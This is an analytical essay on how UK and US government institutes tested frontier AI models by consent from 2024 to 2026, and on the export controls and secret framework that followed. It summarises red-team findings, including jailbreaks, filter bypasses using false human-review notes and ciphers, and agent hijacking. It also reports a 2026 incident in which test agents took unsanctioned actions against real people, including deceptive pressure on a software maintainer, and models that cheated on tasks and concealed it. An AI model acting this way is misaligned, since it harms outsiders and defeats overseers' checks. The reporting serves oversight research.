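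There is good evidence that cooperation improved after the April report. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with the American institute. By November AISI had tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI, according to officials (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). At least some of those were already public, because AISI had published results for five public models in May. The April report therefore describes a slow start and does not show that three companies had permanently refused.

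In May 2024, AISI reported that basic jailbreaks had defeated the safeguards of all five models it tested, but it identified them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers learned that the problem was widespread but not which products had it. AISI may have withheld the names because it feared losing access to models. But it was also publishing results for the first time, and may have hesitated to rank companies using methods that it considered immature.

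### The American agreements and the joint tests

The US AI Safety Institute reached its first formal agreements on 29 August 2024, signing memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements gave the US institute a regular way to make requests but no way to enforce them. The US government made further agreements with developers in May 2026.

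In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to carry out at least one joint test, which they planned to do on a public model. They instead did two on unreleased models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They shared their findings with each company before launch and published joint reports afterwards.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
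| Launch | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Joint report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Public hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 13 | 18 |
| Best result by a comparison model | 14 | 14 |

The hacking challenges come from competitions in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude did about as well as the best model already on sale. OpenAI's o1 did better, and solved three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models could. In software and AI development, neither model was far ahead of models already on sale. The results were useful, but they probably gave neither company reason to regret agreeing to the tests.

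The results were less favorable when both institutes attacked Claude's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks. The American testers got around the built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British testers did so routinely. This time the institutes named the company, but said the result was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic still gave both institutes access to Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025.

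This is some evidence that a company will tolerate public criticism and keep sharing its models, but it is weak, because a flaw that every developer has does little harm to any one of them. The report on o1 had no section on safeguards, so readers could not see how OpenAI's model would have fared against the same attacks.

In their reports, the institutes described the testing period as limited and warned that more time and resources could have produced more findings. They did not publish the number of days or describe any access to the weights or the training data. When the reports came out, customers had already been using Claude for four weeks and o1 for almost two.

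### The one legal duty

American developers did have one legal obligation during this period. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency authority over domestic industry, to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

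The order let the government demand information from developers but not test a model itself. At least until NIST wrote testing standards, a developer could run weak tests and comply by reporting the results. Researchers outside OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold for reporting, so the requirement mainly concerned models that developers had yet to build. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

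President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived. The voluntary arrangement proved more durable than the compulsory one in this case because presidents can revoke an executive order on their own, whereas repealing an act of Congress would have been much harder. The companies also still had their own reasons to want the tests.

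### New names and narrower remits

Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025 and narrowed its remit. The institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would work with the Home Office.

In November 2023 Clifford had told MPs that bias was a safety risk. AISI had demonstrated this at Bletchley with a model that gave less ambitious career advice when cues suggested the user was working class. Dropping the subject brought AISI closer to the Trump administration, which regarded much work on bias as political. It also meant AISI would stop looking for a kind of fault that embarrasses companies. There is no evidence that companies asked for this, and the narrower remit suited a government that wanted to emphasise national security.

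On the day of the renaming, Kyle's department signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using AI in public services. Ten days later the government told Parliament that AISI's work was rooted in its partnerships with frontier companies, and that it would test open and closed models from any country (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The department now wanted the same companies to provide access to their models, help with public services and invest in Britain. If AISI offended a developer, it could put that help and investment at risk as well as its own access.

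The American institute changed more. In March 2025 the magazine Wired reported that NIST had told outside scientists working with the institute to drop terms such as "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change to CAISI and said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation for far too long. CAISI was to look for backdoors and malign influence in AI systems from America's adversaries, and to help American companies stay ahead.

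Neither change gave an institute any new right of access, but CAISI's mission gave it a new reason to be lenient with American models. Because its job includes helping American industry, it may be reluctant to embarrass American companies, even if none ever threatens to withhold a model. Outsiders could not distinguish that reluctance from fear of losing access.

### When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro

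Google DeepMind, the cooperative company in Politico's account of April 2024, faced accusations a year later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". It published no safety documentation that day. About three weeks later it released a short model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Critics complained that the card left out important details about safety.

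In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its Seoul commitments. The letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, objected to the release of Gemini 2.5 without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). TIME reported that Google had given AISI the model only after the public release. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including testing by AISI and other outsiders.

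Both sides could be telling the truth, because AISI did test the model and the truth of Google's statement did not depend on when. Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise is applied. The companies had promised at Seoul to "publicly report" on their models' capabilities and risks, and Google took weeks to publish even a brief account, so the parliamentarians had a good case on transparency. Their case on testing was weaker, because the Seoul text did not require a company to give a model to a government before launch. The late access is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley statement, under which models should be tested both before and after deployment, and harder still to reconcile with Google DeepMind's agreement of June 2023 to give Britain early access.

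The word "experimental" caused much of the trouble. If deployment begins when a company declares a product finished, Google could give many people access to a model and still claim not to have deployed it. If it begins when the public can use the model, the launch on 25 March counted as deployment, and AISI's test came too late to influence it. None of the three sets of promises specified which definition applied. The second makes more sense for safety, because people can misuse a model once they have access to it, whatever its developer calls it.

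In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) reported campaigners' worries that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in this new way. AISI, the body with the most direct interest, did not complain publicly about Google. It may have thought a private conversation was more likely to get it the next model on time, or it may have been satisfied with its later access. The public learned when AISI had received the model because a journalist asked the company, which is a poor way to find out whether a national testing scheme is working.

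### The flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the flaws that CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. These accounts are the most detailed public evidence from the period of what testing with developers' consent can achieve.

CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of the agent's session and impersonate the user. The testers did this by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file divert the agent from its task. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm that summarised the disclosures.

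AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it versions with the safeguards turned off and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. The testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing the product, retraining some of its filters and altering how it enforced its policies.

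Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters that screen conversations with Claude for dangerous material. The testers got past them with notes falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and with harmful questions disguised in ciphers. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that patching this weakness would not be enough and redesigned part of its system.

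This was much deeper access than Clifford had described in 2023, when AISI expected to see models only in the form the public would use. The AI Security Institute said both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, without which its testers probably could not have found some of these flaws. If companies share more as they come to trust a tester, that supports the case for relying on their consent. OpenAI and Anthropic also deserve credit for publishing the failures, since no law obliged them to.

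But the companies decided what to disclose, and they did so after fixing the flaws. AISI's post directed readers to the Anthropic and OpenAI websites for the details. An institute is unlikely to annoy a developer by finding a flaw that the developer fixes in a day and then describes as a success for its security programme. A flaw that the company disputed or refused to fix would be a harder case. If the institutes found any such flaws, neither they nor the companies mentioned them.

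Hersey described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with the testers, and saw their enthusiasm for voluntary testing as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules in both countries. The companies could have that motive and still be sincerely concerned about security. It would also give them a reason not to punish an institute for mild criticism, because a public quarrel would strengthen the case for mandatory testing. Britain still relied on the voluntary approach in October 2025. Asked that month about making tests before release mandatory, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan answered that AISI tested models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers and had examined more than 30, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

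### DeepSeek, which nobody had to ask

China took no part in the session on testing at Bletchley. Clifford told MPs that this was mainly a matter of jurisdiction, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and western ones did not serve customers inside it. That was no longer true by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. DeepSeek also published the weights of its models, so CAISI could test them without asking the company for access.

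CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025, less than three weeks after the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests. The results were harsh:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
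- The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable, particularly at software and cyber tasks, and that GPT-5 mini cost less to run for similar performance. It published no comparable report on a named American company's model in 2025. The public learned about the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent mainly from OpenAI.

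CAISI named and criticised the developer whose consent it did not need, and left the developers whose consent it did need to describe their own faults. This pattern fits the idea that dependence on consent softens a tester, but American policy would have produced it anyway. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI would have had the same instructions and the same commerce secretary even if it had been guaranteed access to every American model.

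The models also differed in ways unrelated to CAISI's motives. DeepSeek may have put less effort into security, in which case a fair tester would have been just as severe. The 8% figure for American models measures resistance to a common jailbreak, so it does not show that they were safe. AISI's testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent when they had time, expertise and inside information. CAISI could have written an alarming report about an American model by using a stronger attack, and a milder one about DeepSeek by omitting the questions about Chinese politics.

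An earlier publication makes it harder to blame dependence on access alone. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the US AI Safety Institute published research on hijacking AI agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the institute's testers devised new ones that raised the rate to 81%. The model was already on sale, but the institute named it even though Anthropic controlled access to the next one. The institute presented the work as a lesson in designing better tests, which made the result less embarrassing than it would have been in a report on Claude's security. Still, its dependence on Anthropic did not stop it from publishing an unflattering result under Biden.

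A report on OpenAI's gpt-oss could have helped to show whether CAISI was blunt about DeepSeek because it did not need the developer's permission or because the developer was Chinese. OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, so CAISI was as free to test it as it was to test DeepSeek's models. A similarly blunt report would have suggested that CAISI spoke more freely when it did not need permission, whatever the developer's nationality. CAISI instead used gpt-oss as one of the American models it compared with DeepSeek's.

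## April to November 2026: Washington puts pressure behind voluntary testing

At the start of 2026, CAISI had formal access agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The government became much more interested in early access that April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

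Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In February the Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply chain risk" for refusing to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was nevertheless using the new model, Mythos, while the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer it to more organisations.

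On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, that staff from other agencies may join the tests, and that testing can take place on classified systems. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

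The agreements gave CAISI more models to test but no new legal powers, and companies could still withdraw, as The Next Web pointed out. NIST listed product improvements and a better understanding of AI within government among the agreements' aims, but not public reports.

### The case for building on voluntary tools

The same day, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably could not require such tests. The New York Times had reported that the administration was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to new models, and Ball and Frazier looked for a law that could support one. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use mainly for sanctions, and the Communications Act of 1934. They thought courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched reading that either law would need.

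They spent longer on the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting requirement. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III provides loans, grants and similar incentives for producing critical materials. Title VII comes closest to a power to require testing, since it includes a power to gather information from companies through testimony and inspection of their books and property. But officials normally use it to find weak points in defence supply chains, and a power to inspect records does not obviously include a power to make a company hand over an unreleased model.

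Ball and Frazier proposed a plan using existing powers. Developers would volunteer any model with materially new capabilities to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. CISA's director could then decide that a "significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, which would open a federal fund to pay for security checks and repairs by public bodies and private companies. Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify, since AISI had found that Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step network attack that would take a person 20 hours.

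They expected developers to agree because a company that skipped the tests would be blamed for any attack that followed, and because cooperation might prevent a mandatory system. Under the plan, a tester's warning would bring help to potential victims even if the developer ignored it. But the government would have no response to a developer that declined testing, and the plan depends on CISA, which, according to the Brennan Center, had lost a third of its staff under Trump.

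### The executive order of 2 June

A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft over fears that it would stifle innovation, and on 2 June he signed a version with 30 days.

The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, which the NSA's director would use to designate some of them "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework, designed with developers, through which a company could:

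- ask whether its model was covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a company that offered two days would still be within its terms.

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, through the director of NIST, and even that role was added to the May draft. CAISI had signed agreements with five developers a month earlier, but the order guarantees it no part in the new system.

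Trump cited no particular statute, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The clause limits only what that section authorises, although critics later accused the administration of contradicting it. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* described the order as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before they can be sold. But the order also began to build a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

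### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was then in contact with White House officials.

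On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive before the letter was sent. The ban took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

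Export law allows this without any test of the model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company in a confidential "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The ban applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, so in practice it cut off everyone.

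The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military use it feared. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

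Neither provision establishes that using a model is the same as receiving it. A customer types a question and reads the answer without seeing the model's weights or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed export rules already exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

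A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised some of these objections. Anthropic complied with the order while disagreeing with it. Even a company with a strong legal case would have found it hard to refuse, because Anthropic lost every customer for its two best models within hours of the ban, and a court case could take months. Ball and Frazier may have been right that the president could not compel a test, but the government had found that it could stop a company from selling a model, and a company that fears this has a good reason to volunteer for tests.

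### How dangerous was the flaw?

According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Fox Business gave the most alarming account of the flaw, reporting in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

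Anthropic gave a very different account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

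The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, suggested an experiment that could have helped settle the matter. It would use real, unrepaired code with a weakness that Mythos had found and exploited but other models could not exploit. Someone who did not know where the weakness was would attack the code using Fable and the Amazon technique, and others would try with weaker models. If Fable did no better, the jailbreak had not unlocked anything special. Anthropic's own comparison is narrower. It shows that the examples in the Amazon report were harmless, but not that the technique would fail on harder targets.

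Anthropic responded by training a new filter. It said the filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

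Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and significant computing power for the testers' research. The company described these as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, and it may have offered some of them anyway. But it published the list on the day the controls ended, so the threat of losing its market may have secured more for testers than the earlier cooperation had.

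### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

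OpenAI complied and, on 26 June, released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. Officials cleared a broad release on 8 July, and it followed the next day.

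In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyber-attacks. No law or order required OpenAI to wait, but it said it had agreed to the process because this seemed the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

Fear of the treatment Anthropic had received two weeks earlier is probably only part of the explanation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. If so, officials were responding at least partly to what the models could do, not just pursuing a quarrel with Anthropic.

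### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Three days later, officials presented it to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, and said they would not publish it. Trump had ordered the agencies to design the framework with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting.

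Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear on the day whether the text was final. She quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a more practical objection from the industry, that companies that had not attended the briefing might not volunteer for a review whose terms they did not know.

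National security can justify some of this secrecy, since a published list of tests could give attackers ideas. But the June order classified only the process for measuring cyber capabilities, not the framework. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests secret but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the groups praised the administration's efforts on AI but insisted that a federal review of frontier models be public. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

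### Is this a licensing system?

The administration denied that it required a licence, meaning permission obtained before acting, but critics with very different politics thought that it now did in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the framework as "voluntary" in name only, because the government was deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. It warned that officials could give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor's through.

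In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) thought the informal system might be worse than an official one. He opposed a formal regulator for AI. But a body like the FDA must at least base its decisions on technical evidence, explain them and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the officials who had stopped its product. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is a senior fellow, also described the order as creating involuntary licensing.

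Londoño went further and predicted retaliation against companies that did not submit to the supposedly voluntary tests. Anthropic's case is poor evidence for this because, by the company's account, the US government and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The June controls therefore show that cooperating with testers does not protect a company from a ban. No developer is known to have refused a test, so the controls do not show what would happen to one that did.

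The administration said in its defence that it had acted on a specific danger. Officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business, and the White House called the bans "a last resort", according to CEPA. That phrase implies that officials had tried persuasion first, and the calls on 12 June may have been the attempt. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the executive order as a standard version of what companies already did, since OpenAI had its own programme for giving trusted cyber defenders early access.

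The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A government that learns of a serious flaw in a widely used model needs some way to act quickly. The stronger complaint is the lack of published standards. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that shares in one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the suspension.

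"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch, because OpenAI had a finished model and waited for officials to approve its release. The term fits the Fable launch less well, because Anthropic released the model without a comparable restriction and the government intervened three days later. Two cases in one month do not establish a settled system, but they would lead most developers to ask the government before launching a model with similar abilities.

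Both companies wanted the arrangement to change. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic went further and said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Several bills in Congress would create such a power.

### Pressure from the White House

Testers may go easy on a company when their access depends only on its consent. After June 2026, an American developer had reason to hesitate before refusing a government tester, because the same government could take its product off the market. This should make CAISI less afraid of companies, but it also gives CAISI more reason to fear the White House, which controls its leadership and duties.

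The White House had already used that control by May, forcing out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, after four days. He had given up valuable shares and moved across the country for the job. The Next Web attributed his removal to his connection with Anthropic, which the administration was fighting. Keeping recent employees of a tested company out of such a post can be a sensible protection against capture, but Burns's successor, Chris Fall, would also have learned that a director whose loyalties the White House doubted might not last a week.

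The earlier example, with its invented numbers, can show how the two pressures combine. In it, an institute did better to publish an unwelcome finding if the chance of losing all future access was below 25%. Suppose the threat of sanctions cuts the chance that a company retaliates from 30% to 10%. The institute should then publish. But if the finding also contradicts the White House, and this adds a separate 20% chance that officials take testing away from the institute, the combined risk is 28% and the institute would again do better to stay quiet.

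Readers would also find it harder to correct for political pressure than for pressure from companies, because they would need to know what the administration wanted before guessing which way a report leaned. If a tester fears only companies, readers can assume that its reports understate the dangers. If it fears the White House, it might exaggerate a flaw in the model of a company that the administration dislikes and play down the same flaw in a favoured company's model. It might also keep quiet about evidence that a ban was unnecessary.

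This worry has limits. The White House has its own reasons to want accurate tests, since restricting harmless models would damage an industry it wants to lead the world, and officials who miss a dangerous model may have to answer for an attack. CAISI can also give frank advice in private, although its parent department both commissions that advice and decides whether to restrict a model.

### What CAISI did in June, and what nobody outside can check

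There is no public evidence that CAISI tested the Amazon technique before the Commerce Department acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick could still have consulted CAISI without involving another agency, because CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department.

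CAISI's role after the ban is a little clearer. The Executive Brief, an online digest, reported in *Anthropic’s team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban* that Fall was among the staff who led technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Anthropic later reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its judgement gave little support to the decision to pull the model from the market. It could still have supported the ban, because safeguards that are very good overall can have one serious flaw. But the account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which benefited from it. Outsiders could not know whether Anthropic had described the findings fully unless CAISI published them, and a report that made the ban look unnecessary would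 have embarrassed the secretary to whom the centre answers.

In August, the senators asked the administration to explain the roles of CAISI, the NSA and other agencies. Several of the nine questions in their letter bear directly on whether testers are independent. The senators asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, how a company can challenge a finding, and how the government records model changes that it demands informally. Without such records, a company could weaken or alter a product under threat and the public would see only an ordinary update.

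Secrecy also makes it impossible to compare cases. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 may have received different treatment because their risks differed, because OpenAI consulted officials earlier, or because the administration was on worse terms with Anthropic. Telling these explanations apart would require the test results and the standard officials applied. CAISI's silence about a model could now reflect White House instructions, as well as classification or an agreement with the developer.

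In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about the framework, including which models it covers and who has seen it. Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, also asked whether developers in the scheme can still share models with foreign governments. AISI needed an answer after the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models from the institute.

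## August to December 2026: the UK institute publishes, loses access and regains it

On 1 September 2026, four weeks after AISI published an unflattering report on one of Anthropic's models, the company released its next model without letting AISI test it. AISI reportedly regained access in October. No other episode comes as close to testing whether an institute loses access for publishing unflattering findings. But the White House was also asking companies that month to keep new models from AISI, so the result is hard to interpret.

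### The August report

In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent must find a protected piece of data. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving one of the test systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, staff ended every run within an hour. They then found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

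AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a real maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

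The rate of nine runs in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI also admitted several faults of its own:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
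- In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed telling.
- AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Its general security monitoring caught the problem afterwards.

These faults do not fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it.

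AISI named both companies and gave figures for each model, whereas in 2024 it had used colours in place of five models' names. Two weeks before naming the companies, it had also reported bluntly that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The August report is weaker evidence of courage than it first appears, because AISI would have struggled to keep the July incident quiet. A stranger had caught the malicious code, and AISI had to warn GitHub, which hosted the project, and the other people affected. Anthropic had also disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. If AISI had said nothing and the story had leaked, AISI would have looked far worse than it did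 by publishing.

Neither company objected in public. Anthropic looked forward to working with AISI on the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to make such tests safer, the technology site CTech reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged the incident, pointed out that the model had been "deliberately given internet access", and announced an in-depth analysis.

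### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 the next day. The model was for work in cyber security and the life sciences, had relaxed safeguards, and went only to approved organisations. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that it was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic announced that it was restricting the model to "a set of US organisations" and working with the American government to expand access, including to partners abroad.

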